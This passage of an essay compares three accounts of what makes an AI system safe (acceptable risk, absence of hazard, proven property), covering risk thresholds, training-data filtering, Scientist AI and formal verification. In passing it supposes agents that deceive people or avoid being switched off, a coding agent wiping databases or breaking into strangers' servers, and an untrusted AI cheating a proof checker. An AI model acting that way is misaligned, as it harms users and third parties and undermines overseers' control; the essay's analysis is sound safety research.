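| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Just passes |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Fails by a factor of ten |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Fails by a factor of ten |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | Passes even without safeguards |

A tenfold error in either of the first two columns is enough to reverse the result, and such errors are easy to make here, partly because nobody knows how many people would try. The safeguards matter just as much, because if they stop 80% of the extra successes instead of 90%, the remaining risk doubles.

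Industrial engineers grade protective equipment on a scale called safety integrity levels. In the version that Khlaaf and West print, equipment at the lowest level works at least 90% of the time and cuts the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. Equipment at the highest level cuts it by a factor of at least 10,000. The model in the example therefore needs safeguards at the lowest level if 1,000 people try, and at the next level, which starts at 99%, if 10,000 do. But the comparison makes AI safeguards look better than they are. Engineers can estimate how often a pressure valve sticks by looking at other valves, whereas a person attacking an AI system can keep trying until something gets through.

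The extra chance of success is hard to measure too. Koessler and colleagues describe breaking it down by having separate assessors estimate how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. Suppose there are five stages, and a novice working alone has a one in ten chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all five is one in 100,000. If the model raises the chance at a single stage from 10% to 11%, it adds one in a million to the overall chance, the figure in the example. If it doubles the chance at every stage, the overall chance becomes 32 times as large.

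To detect the capability threshold, which is an extra one in ten million, testers would have to notice a rise at one stage from 10% to 10.1%, and a laboratory study would need more than a million volunteers to do that. In practice, the people setting the threshold have to judge what a test score implies, so the threshold is less precise than the original limit they derive it from.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk is hard to estimate. AI has few past accidents to learn from, and estimates of rare and extreme events are poor in any field. Developers also know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* later attempted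 to compare risk directly with a limit, using illustrative dollar estimates.

Even a rough estimate of risk is useful, because it makes people consider likelihood. In 2024, according to Koessler and colleagues, companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who want to do the harm have no access to the model. It can also make a threshold too lax, if a company dismisses a modest ability that very many people would misuse.

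### Who decides how much is too much

The question "how safe is safe enough?" goes back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on civilian nuclear power. In 1969 he tried to answer it from historical statistics. He reasoned that if people have used a technology for decades despite the deaths it causes, their behaviour is evidence of how much risk they accept for that much benefit. He recommended that the risk from nuclear power be no higher than the routine risks of living that people normally accept, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He wanted designers to aim far lower, at about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

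The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff became one of the main critics of this method. People often live with a risk because they have no better choice. A man who drives an old car to work may have no bus to take and no money for a newer car, so his driving does not show that he finds the danger acceptable. In a 1978 survey, Fischhoff and several colleagues asked people directly whether risks were acceptable, and respondents generally thought that existing risks were too high. Starr's method is also hard to apply to new technologies, because there is no long record of behaviour to draw on.

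Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, also challenges the idea that some risks are so small that nobody needs to consider them. He argues that we should judge a risk together with the benefits of the technology that brings it, and consider the views of everyone who may be exposed. This counts against using any single number for all purposes, such as the yearly one-in-a-million chance of death that many regulators use for individuals. A patient may gladly take that chance for a useful medicine, but could reasonably object if a neighbour imposed an equal chance on her by storing fireworks against her wall.

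How a harm is spread can matter as much as its total. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people each disabled for a day. The number of lost days is the same, but the first case is worse on what he called the individual scale of values. Some regulators also consider who is exposed. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable.

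Khlaaf and West accuse AI developers of excluding the public from decisions about acceptable risk. They read Starr as saying that in a democracy, experts only estimate the risk, and elected representatives and regulators then decide how much of it society will bear. They argue that AI companies now do both, and justify this with talk of an arms race with China and of speculative threats to human existence. They write mainly about military AI, where accepting a level of risk may mean choosing how many deaths to tolerate.

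They also object to how the companies state their goals. A promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" gives no number and does not define a catastrophe, so nobody can verify that the company kept it. They criticise Google DeepMind for using a safety case to produce a target. In established practice, they write, a safety case only shows that a system meets a target, which comes from an earlier decision about how much risk people will tolerate. A company that both sets the target and argues that it has met it can adjust the target to suit its argument.

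The charge is fair about who decides, because the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic judge their own companies' remaining risk. But governments could have named an acceptable level of risk themselves and instead left the task to the companies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and the summit's hosts published these commitments. Starr's example also fits Khlaaf and West's argument less well than they suggest, since he recommended limits for nuclear power while holding that experts should only estimate risk. He could answer that a recommendation is not a decision, but an expert's number tends to be adopted when nobody else proposes one.

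Koessler and colleagues, who are much friendlier to the companies' approach, also say that regulators are the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. But they worry that a firm limit gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Parliament could set an excellent limit, and the public would gain nothing if the company then chose favourable assumptions. Outside assessors, or a regulator that makes its own estimate, would help.

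Some experts suspect that the public would misjudge which risks are acceptable. Möller (2006), in *Safety and decision-making*, criticises the common claim that people are irrational about risk. The claim rests on the assumption that people should follow experts whenever the experts know more, but Möller argues that it also matters how uncertain the experts' knowledge is. A farmer who learns that a new chemical plant nearby has a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning her well can accept that the engineers know far more chemistry than she does, and still doubt that they know enough to give such an exact figure.

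### Whether a small addition can be safe

Anyone who sets a limit on risk has to specify whether it covers the total risk from a technology or only the marginal risk of one release. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer the marginal figure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because it would be odd to blame a model for attacks that people would have made anyway. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

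But the risk a release adds depends on what is already available. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, would-be attackers can use that one, so releasing the model from the worked example without safeguards adds almost no risk and easily meets the limit. If the rival then withdraws its model, the new one adds 0.001 disasters a year and exceeds the limit by a factor of ten, even though the model itself hasn't changed. OpenAI's provision for adjusting its safeguards when a rival is less careful depends on the same kind of comparison.

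If two neighbours each leave a garden gate to the same deep pond unlocked, either can truthfully say that locking one gate would do little good, because small children living nearby could use the other. The marginal risk of each open gate is low, but a child may still drown. Koessler and colleagues see this danger in AI, where each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

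Small additions can also add up. If 20 companies each release a model that adds 0.0001 disasters a year by a separate route, each model meets the limit. Together they add 0.002 disasters a year, or one every 500 years, which is 20 times what the government was willing to accept from one model. The 20 assessments don't cover whether it would accept that total.

A defender of the marginal measure can reply that acceptability always involves comparison. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal when it set its safety goals, which seems reasonable because a nuclear plant that replaces a more dangerous coal plant leaves people better off. However, a second AI model does not usually replace the first, so people still face all the earlier risks, plus any risk the second model adds.

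Low marginal risk can therefore make a release defensible. If withholding a model would protect nobody and would deprive many people of something useful, a company has a good reason to release it. But to call the model safe, the company would need to show that the risk from using it is itself acceptable, because an attacker can still harm people with the model even if similar ones are available.

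An action can also carry an acceptable risk without being safe. A surgeon may offer an operation that kills one patient in ten to someone who will otherwise die within a week. The patient has every reason to accept, but nobody would call the operation safe. Anyone who defines safety as acceptable risk has to explain this, and could say that "safe" applies only when the risk would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, without such a desperate alternative. That is sensible, but it means that large benefits, or a bad enough situation, can justify taking a risk without making it a safe one. Likewise, an AI company that argues for releasing a model because it might cure diseases is giving a reason to accept the risk, which doesn't show that the model is safe.

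### An unsinkable ship with lifeboats

Hansson raises a different objection, that safety also concerns what we don't know. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts find that the chance of its sinking is extremely low. They calculate that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they would be expected to save, and that the same money would save more lives elsewhere. On these figures, the ship should sail without lifeboats.

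Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result could then be a disaster. The builders of the *Titanic* divided its hull into sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed it could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

He finds the same attitude in ordinary engineering. A designer who uses a safety factor of two designs a bridge to hold, by calculation, twice the greatest load it will carry. Some of this extra strength allows for heavier traffic or weaker steel than expected, and engineers can often assign probabilities to those. The rest allows for a faulty theory, an unforeseen kind of failure, or a mistake by the designer. Hansson doubts that a calculation can adjust for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Möller also concludes that an adequate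 concept of safety has to include reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

One possible answer is to assign a probability to the analysts being wrong. Suppose they put the chance of sinking at one in ten million per voyage, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a basic error and the ship will sink on one voyage in 100. The possible error adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000 per voyage, which is 100 times the chance the analysts calculated. The lifeboats now cost about $10 million for each life saved, and the recommendation to leave them off looks much weaker.

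This explains the lifeboats without a new concept of safety, but it relies on the one-in-1,000 figure, and nobody knows whether that figure is right for a new kind of ship. If the chance of a basic error were one in a million, it would add only one in 100 million to the risk, and the lifeboats would look wasteful again. Hansson's engineer fits them without having to know the chance of a basic error.

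Terje Aven, a risk researcher, offers a way to keep the acceptable-risk definition by changing what "risk" means. His *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* lists as myths the ideas that risk equals an expected value, such as the average number of deaths, and that probabilities can express it. He also rejects the idea that risk is simply uncertainty. Aven (2010) gives the example of an offshore oil and gas installation, where everyone agrees that operation involves some risk of fires, explosions and spills, but it is difficult to say precisely what that risk is.

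*Not all risk is risk* (2010), a summary of a paper that compares eight common definitions, explains that relying on probabilities is a problem because they depend on assumptions that can leave out surprises. On the wider view, risk includes both what might happen and how uncertain we are about it. The ship without lifeboats then carries more risk than the analysts calculated, because their figure is only as reliable as its assumptions. A person can call that risk unacceptable while still using the original definition of safety.

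Aven's reply works, but it weakens much of the appeal of acceptable risk, which came from limits that engineers can compare with an estimate, such as one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can set a limit of 0.0001 on a quantity that includes our ignorance, so under the wider definition this comparison becomes one part of a larger judgement. Aven seems content with this, as his list of myths also includes the belief that fixed criteria for accepting risk help to achieve a high standard of safety. One reason to agree with him is that a company may stop looking for problems once it has met its number.

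In practice, Hansson and Aven would ask for much the same things. The model in the worked example passed with an estimate of 0.0001, but the estimate depended on a guess about how many people would try to misuse it. Both would want to know how good that guess was and what would happen if it was wrong. A company that can cut off access within an hour has a way to limit the harm, but it can't withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download.

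### The coding agent

The invented coding agent passed its test by doing no serious harm in 30,000 tasks. To judge whether it is safe on the acceptable-risk account, we need to know how often it will do serious harm and what rate of serious harm is acceptable. We can't learn either from the company's criterion.

Suppose a regulator consulted the people affected and set a limit of ten seriously harmful actions a year. At 10 million tasks a day, the agent handles 3.65 billion a year, so the limit allows serious harm in at most one task in 365 million. A clean run of 30,000 tasks is far too short to show that the agent meets the limit, because such a run would be unsurprising even if the agent did serious harm hundreds of times a day.

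The regulator might also want separate limits for harm to customers and harm to third parties. Customers choose to use the agent, benefit from the software it writes, and can keep backups in case it wipes a database. If the agent breaks into someone else's server, the server's owner never chose to use the agent and gets no benefit from it. Neither group has been asked what rate of harm it would accept, and a rate that customers would tolerate could be unacceptable to third parties.

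The agent is not safe by Lowrance's wording, because nobody entitled to accept its risks has judged them acceptable. It may already be safe by Habli's, if the true rate of harm is low enough, but the company lacks the evidence to say so.

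## Safe as having no hazard

Under the second account of safety, a system is safe if the source of harm is absent and unsafe if it is present, however rarely anyone gets hurt. A zoo that keeps a tiger in a strong cage is therefore not safe from tigers, even though the tiger is unlikely to bite a visitor. Applying this account to the coding agent does not require knowing how often it would do serious harm.

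### Replacing the dangerous part

Hydrogen lifts an airship well, but it burns, so crews had to guard against sparks and leaks. Helium doesn't burn, and it lifts more than nine-tenths as much. The crew of a helium airship doesn't need to estimate the chance of a hydrogen fire.

Engineers call this inherently safe design. Hansson puts it first in his list of four common practices, and explains that the designer excludes a potential hazard instead of enclosing it. In a chemical plant, engineers would rather replace a poisonous ingredient with a milder one than run the poison through sealed equipment. They can also carry out a reaction at low temperature and pressure, so that the plant doesn't need a vessel strong enough to contain a violent one. Another practice on the list is to add devices that shut a machine down when something goes wrong, such as the handle that stops a train if the driver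 falls asleep, but these devices can fail, and the hazard is still there when they do.

Removing a hazard therefore protects people even if maintenance is poor and operators are careless. It also partly answers Hansson's worry that a risk calculation may be wrong, since nobody has to calculate the probability of a leak that can't happen.

Designers can only remove the hazards they know about. Around 1930, refrigerator makers began replacing ammonia and other poisonous gases with CFCs, which neither burn nor poison people in ordinary use. Decades later, chemists discovered that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. An engineer can be sure that one hazard is gone without being sure that the replacement is harmless.

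### Leveson's definition

*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) defends an absolute definition, common in the US defence industry, in which safety means the absence of any condition that could kill or injure people, make workers ill, harm the environment, or damage or destroy equipment and other property. Unlike definitions based on acceptable risk, it does not consider the cost of preventing harm.

She mainly objects that weaker definitions, such as risk "as low as reasonably practicable", leave open who decides. Acceptable risk has the same problem. She doubts that most people would call their bank accounts secure if they were broken into only twice a month, or an "acceptable" number of times. She accepts that engineers often fall short of the absolute standard, but wants everyone to start from the same ideal and then measure how close a system comes to it.

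Engineers should therefore eliminate a hazard if they can, although doing so may defeat the purpose of the system. If they cannot, they should try, in order of preference, to make the hazard occur less often, stop it from causing an accident, or limit the damage.

Leveson's wording is less strict than it first appears. She restates her definition as freedom from losses, but by that standard a car with a split brake hose is safe while it sits in a garage, even though the dangerous condition is present. In a summary table she also writes of freedom from "unacceptable losses", as identified by the people with a stake in the system, which seems to reintroduce the disputed word. She probably means that people can decide which kinds of loss matter, for example by ignoring scratched paint, but not how many of those losses to accept, such as two deaths a year.

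One of Leveson's examples is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that concentrates on a single hazard, a submarine's inability to control flooding and recover from it. Before the programme began in 1963, the navy lost a submarine in peacetime about every two or three years. In the next 57 years, it lost none that was in the programme. Leveson notes that the programme avoids untestable arguments from probabilities. However, submarines still operate under water, so the navy has controlled the hazard very well without removing it. The example is better evidence for concentrating on a named hazard than for defining safety as the absence of hazards.

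### Roads on which nobody can die

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The goal did not include preventing every minor injury or dented bumper.

Before the Vision Zero policy, road engineers generally called a road safe if it would not itself cause a crash, for example by misleading drivers about who had right of way. But people still die on such roads because they make mistakes. Strict supporters of Vision Zero call a road system safe only if its users cannot be killed or seriously injured, however they or anyone else behaves. Drivers must still obey the rules, but if they don't, the people who design and run the system have to take further measures.

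One result was a three-lane road with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The middle lane serves each direction in turn, so that drivers can overtake every few kilometres. A driver who falls asleep and drifts across the road hits the barrier instead of an oncoming lorry. This design cuts deaths by around 80%. Between 1997 and 2019, yearly deaths on Swedish roads fell from 541 to 221, although safer cars probably contributed too.

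Another argument for aiming at zero is practical. Emmit Nelson, who led an American construction industry task force on accidents, imagined a company with 100 employees and five serious injuries in a year. The owner sets a target of two for the next year. On 1 January, each employee can reasonably think that an injury to them would be within the target, which they couldn't think if the target were zero.

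Critics say nobody can reach zero. Wolff calls a duty to eliminate all known risks to workers an impossible aim, and RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, says absolute safety is impossible. Even the speed limits associated with Vision Zero, such as 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians, leave about a 10% chance of death in the crashes they are meant to make survivable.

These objections don't count against zero harm as a goal, since a goal can be useful even if nobody reaches it. But if "safe" meant zero harm from any cause, no road, staircase or bath would be safe. The definition works better if it applies to one hazard at a time. A meal with no peanuts is safe for someone whose only allergy is to peanuts, even though she could still choke on it.

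### Whether "safe" comes in degrees

Hansson, Niklas Möller and Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that there are two concepts of safety. In the absolute sense, a thing is safe only if it poses no risk, while in the relative sense it can be more or less safe. The title of Hansson's 2012 paper, *Safety is an inherently inconsistent concept*, makes the stronger claim that the conflict between these senses is part of the concept itself.

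A parent who asks whether a playground is safe wants to hear that her child won't get hurt there. The same parent may say that one playground is safer than another, and choose it knowing that children sometimes fall off the swings. No single definition fits both remarks. If Hansson is right, the absolute account captures the reassurance people want from the word "safe" but doesn't fit much of what they say when they compare things. The acceptable-risk account has the opposite problem. If so, neither side can settle the dispute by claiming to have found the one true meaning.

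Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, studied how people use these words in practice. According to the summary of Boholm's thesis, *Risk, language and discourse*, their evidence came from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts. They coded the grammar and context of "safe", "secure" and "risky" and the matching nouns. They found that people frequently use all three adjectives in the comparative, as in "safer", and took this as evidence against treating them as all-or-nothing concepts. They also found so many senses of "safe" and "safety" that a single definition would be extremely difficult to give.

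The comparatives are weaker evidence than they seem. People also say that one table is flatter than another, although a perfectly flat table has no bumps. "Safer" could likewise mean "closer to having no danger", which fits Leveson's plan to measure how close a system comes to the ideal. The variety of senses is stronger evidence. It suggests that a company using "safe" in the absolute sense has to say so, because its customers may understand the word differently.

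### Taking knowledge out of a model

The most direct way to apply this account to AI is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. A language model learns from a large body of text, some of which would help a person make a biological weapon. Developers usually leave that knowledge in the model and train it to refuse certain requests, so the hazard remains. Anyone who can download the model can train it again until it stops refusing. If developers instead filter out the dangerous documents before training, the model never learns from them.

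In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. To filter the text, the researchers used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a trained classifier to select which of those to remove.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 further steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models given existing safeguards after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

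Anthropic reported a more modest result in the same year, when filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced the hazard but did not remove it. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering cut the model's margin above random guessing by a third. For example, if guessing earns 25% and an unfiltered model scores 34%, the filtered model would score 31%.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that their method removed as much of it as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also worked better on larger models. For the largest, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting the computing power used in training by a factor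 of about 7,000. But their models were small by current standards, and medicine is a much broader subject than the making of one weapon, so the figure may not hold for larger models or narrower subjects.

### How removed knowledge can return

O'Brien and colleagues found that their method was limited because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request, for example by a search tool. A system could therefore reintroduce the hazard even though it was largely absent from the model itself.

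A model that understands ordinary biology and reasons well may be able to work out some of the hazardous knowledge its developer removed, and the skills that help it design a vaccine may also help it design a weapon. The overlap is even greater in computer security, because a programmer repairing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it both have to find it first. A developer can filter out a narrow body of knowledge that few honest users need, but removing the ability to reason would ruin the product.

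A defender can reply that removing one hazard is worthwhile even if others remain. In 1933 the helium-filled American airship *Akron* crashed into the sea in a storm, killing 73 of the 76 people on board, but this was no reason to go back to hydrogen. Similarly, a novice using a filtered model has to find the missing documents and recognise which are accurate. This may be enough to stop him, though it would hardly slow down an expert. Filtering is especially valuable for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall it if other safeguards fail.

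This is a good argument for filtering, but it supports only a narrow claim. A developer who removes the details of one weapon from a model may be able to call the model safer in that respect. To call the whole system safe in the same respect, the developer would also have to consider what the system can look up.

### A system that predicts but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose an AI system that would be intelligent but have no goals of its own and no means of acting on the world. They call it **Scientist AI**. They are concerned about AI agents that combine intelligence with goals and the means to act. An agent with almost any goal may have a reason to deceive people or to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

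One part of the design generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. If a doctor asked whether a new drug would damage the kidneys, the system would weigh the competing explanations of the trial results and might answer that the probability is 30%. Its training would reward it for explaining the world, not for pleasing or imitating people.

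Under the Scientist AI proposal, researchers would use the system to speed up science, including research on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the operator's software would block the action if the probability was too high. Somebody would have to decide what probability is too high, so the guardrail brings back the question of acceptable risk, even if the predictor itself has no hazard.

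The paper describes a design and does not test a finished system, so it can't show that a very capable predictor would be free of goals. Even if the predictor had no goals, people could supply them. Someone could ask which action is most likely to make him rich, carry out the answer, describe the result and ask again. A short program could run this loop without him, and the predictor and the program together would then be an agent. An accurate answer can also be dangerous by itself, such as one that explains how to make a virus spread faster.

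### Whether harmless systems would be too weak

Leveson accepts that eliminating a hazard may require giving up too much of what a system is for. Her account of hospitals shows that eliminating one hazard may also create another, since patients can be harmed by missing the treatment they need as well as by receiving the wrong one. A medical chatbot that never answers, and so can't give bad advice, would fail to tell a man with chest pains to call an ambulance.

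Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks whether a person would want to eat poison, something non-toxic, or something edible. He is criticising the car industry's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and he thinks acceptable safety requires more. His comparison also counts against the idea that a harmless system is good enough, because something non-toxic, such as cardboard, may still not be edible.

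This objection is more serious when more of a system's usefulness comes from its dangerous part. An airship that switches from hydrogen to helium loses less than a tenth of its lift, and the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* did not visibly reduce performance in other subjects. An AI system that could not act would lose far more of its usefulness, because many customers want a system that does the work for them. If one company sells only a predictor, its customers may buy an agent from a rival, and the hazard will exist anyway. Whether governments should then limit what every company may build is a separate question.

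Still, a system that could reliably predict the results of experiments would not be weak, since its predictions alone might save years of laboratory work. But as those predictions became more useful to scientists, they would also become more useful to attackers. The objection is therefore strongest against narrow or silent systems, while a powerful predictor is more likely to fail the account's own test.

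### The coding agent

On this account, the hypothetical coding agent is not safe, because it can delete a customer's database and reach strangers' servers over the internet. It kept both abilities after passing the test of 30,000 tasks, and it would still have them after a hundred years without an accident.

The company could guard against each of these harms. If the agent had access only to a copy of the database, it could not itself wipe the original. If it ran on a computer with no network connection, it could not break into a stranger's server from there. Without a connection, though, it would be less useful, because programmers often need to look things up or download other people's code.

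But customers will run the software the agent writes, often on computers that have both the passwords and the connection. An agent that can write a program to tidy a database can also write one that empties it. To remove that hazard completely, the company would have to sell something that doesn't write software.

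## Safe as having a proven property

On the third account of safety, a system is safe when somebody has proved that it satisfies a specification that rules out the harm. The system can keep a dangerous ability as long as the proof covers every way it might use that ability. For example, a company can't take away the coding agent's ability to delete files without making the agent much less useful, but it might be able to prove that the agent will never delete the wrong ones.

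"Proved" has its mathematical meaning here. Adding a million pairs of even numbers gives an even sum every time, but these trials don't rule out an exception among the untested pairs. A proof does so by showing that every even number is twice a whole number, so the sum of two even numbers is twice the sum of those whole numbers and is therefore even. This covers every pair, including pairs too large to write down. Supporters of this account want the same kind of argument about machines.

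### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, gives the best-known version of the account. It describes a family of approaches that share three parts. The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The **verifier** produces a proof that other people can check, showing that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

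For example, a lift must never move with its doors open. That rule is the specification. The world model describes how the lift responds to its motor and how long the brakes take to stop it. The verifier looks for a proof that the control program satisfies the rule for every possible sequence of button presses. Without the world model, the verifier could at most prove that the program sends a stop signal before the doors open, not that the lift has stopped by then.

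Real brakes sometimes fail, so a specification may have to limit the probability of a harm rather than rule it out. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the research plan for a British government programme, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Somebody still has to choose that limit, as on the acceptable-risk account, but here the developer has to derive the probability from an explicit model that others can inspect.

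One reason this approach suits AI is that proofs are much easier to check than to find. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. Similarly, an untrusted AI system could search for a proof, and a small, trusted program could check it. If the AI made a mistake or cheated, the check would fail. Dalrymple makes this point in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), where he argues that such a checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its work is correct in all cases.

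The approach also narrows the search for errors, because anyone who doubts the proof about the lift must think the world model, the specification or the checker is wrong. Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to examine those most carefully.

### A proof in four steps

A neural network with a single unit controls a robot arm. It takes two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and outputs max(0, 2*a* − *b*). That is, it doubles the first reading, subtracts the second, and replaces any negative result with zero. Many larger networks repeat steps like this one thousands or millions of times.

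An engineer can find the largest possible output with interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity can take.

1. 2*a* lies between 0 and 2.
2. −*b* lies between −1 and 0.
3. Adding these, 2*a* − *b* lies between −1 and 2.
4. Replacing negative values with zero, the output lies between 0 and 2.

So the output never exceeds 2. There are infinitely many combinations of readings, and the engineer has covered them all without trying one.

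To turn this into a claim about safety, she also needs a world model and a specification. Suppose that in her world model the arm moves at 0.1 metres per second for each unit of output, and that her specification limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second. The greatest possible speed is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres per second, so the arm satisfies the specification.

The arm could still hurt somebody. If a faulty sensor gives *a* = 1.5 while *b* = 0, the output is 3 and the arm moves at 0.3 metres per second. The proof covered only readings between 0 and 1. If the sensors work but a worn gear makes the arm move at 0.15 metres per second for each unit, an output of 2 also gives 0.3, because the world model is now wrong. Even if the arm stays within 0.2 metres per second, the engineer has not proved that this speed is harmless. It may be gentle enough when the arm holds a sponge but much too fast when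 it holds a knife.

She can fix the first problem by adding a line to the program that replaces any reading above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. The limit of 2 then holds whatever the sensor readings are. The other two problems are harder because they depend on facts about gears and knives that she can't discover by working on the network.

### Whether the doubt has only moved

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, raised a version of this worry with Dalrymple in the episode *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He said he had never understood how anyone would become confident enough in a world model to let an AI system act on it. The uncertainty about the AI seemed to have moved to the world model.

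Dalrymple replied that a good engineering design, such as a computer chip, can have billions of parts, while the best scientific theories are fairly simple and have held up for a long time. Under his plan, the design and its proof may be too complicated for anyone to follow, since a computer checks them, but the assumptions stay just simple enough for the scientific community to examine. He thinks this examination could require many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

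He also said that people often expect too much of a world model. It has to support proofs of limited claims, such as that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but it doesn't have to forecast the weather 15 years ahead.

Defining safety as a proven property works well for lifts and power grids, where the physics is well understood and the harm is easy to describe. It is less convincing when the harm depends on what people do. No short, well-tested theory predicts how a lonely teenager will respond to a chatbot, or what a stranger will do with a piece of software, so a proof about such cases would rest on a model that nobody has good reason to believe.

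### Why larger networks are harder

Interval arithmetic is quick, but the ranges it gives can be too wide. For example, *x* − *x* is always zero, but if *x* lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. In a large network, the same input reaches a unit by many routes, so these errors build up from layer to layer. The engineer may calculate an upper bound of 500 for an output that never exceeds 2, and she can't tell from that bound whether the network is dangerous.

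She can get an exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. The unit in the robot arm has two cases, one where 2*a* − *b* is negative, so the output is zero, and one where it isn't negative. Two units have four combinations of cases, and 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools avoid checking most of these by using improved versions of interval arithmetic to rule out large groups at once. Logicians have shown that no method can settle every question about every program, but for neural networks the number of cases becomes a problem long before that limit matters.

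One of the field's standard test problems is a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 parameters. Researchers have also tried their tools on image-recognition networks with more than 100 million parameters, though usually to prove something modest, for example that tiny changes to one particular picture won't change the label the network gives it.

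The annual competition for these tools gives a fair idea of the state of the art. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones. The organisers ran every tool on hardware of equal cost, and teams fixed their settings before seeing the final problems. These rules make the comparison trustworthy, but the competition covered only properties that somebody had already managed to write as mathematics.

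A separate contest in 2026 dealt with networks that control a physical system, such as a vehicle. Verifying these networks is harder in one respect, because each output affects the network's next input, so the verifier has to track the network and the physical system together over time. Researchers ran four tools on 12 problems.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 13 million times as many as one of the aircraft networks. The leading companies now seldom publish the size of their models. Nobody has proved that a model of this kind will not help someone build a weapon or deceive its user, and size is only part of the reason.

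The other difficulty is writing the specification. *Science of Safe AI* says that formal verification has "serious scalability challenges" and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no formula. An engineer can express "the drone does not hit the ceiling" as a limit on its height, but has no such formula for "the answer does not mislead the patient". The same problem affects vision. Researchers usually prove that a network will tolerate small numerical changes to the pixels in an image, but in real use the changes come from rain, fog or a sticker on a road sign.

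### Software that withstood attack

Ordinary software is easier to verify than a neural network, because people wrote each line for a reason. The most famous example of verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what each program on a computer may access. In 2009 its developers published a proof that about 8,700 lines of its code behave exactly as its specification describes. They assumed that the hardware, some hand-written low-level code, and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, all worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

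These assumptions can fail in practice. In 2018 researchers revealed that many common processors could leak secrets from one program to another through a feature designed to make them faster. A proof that assumes the hardware is correct gives no protection against such leaks.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested how well such proofs hold up in practice. In its HACMS programme, engineers put seL4 and other verified components into working vehicles, including a helicopter, and security experts then attacked them. According to Ammann, the verified components withstood sustained attack. The attacks also tested the proofs' assumptions, which the proofs themselves cannot do. If the hardware or the specification had been badly wrong, the attackers would have had a good chance of finding out.

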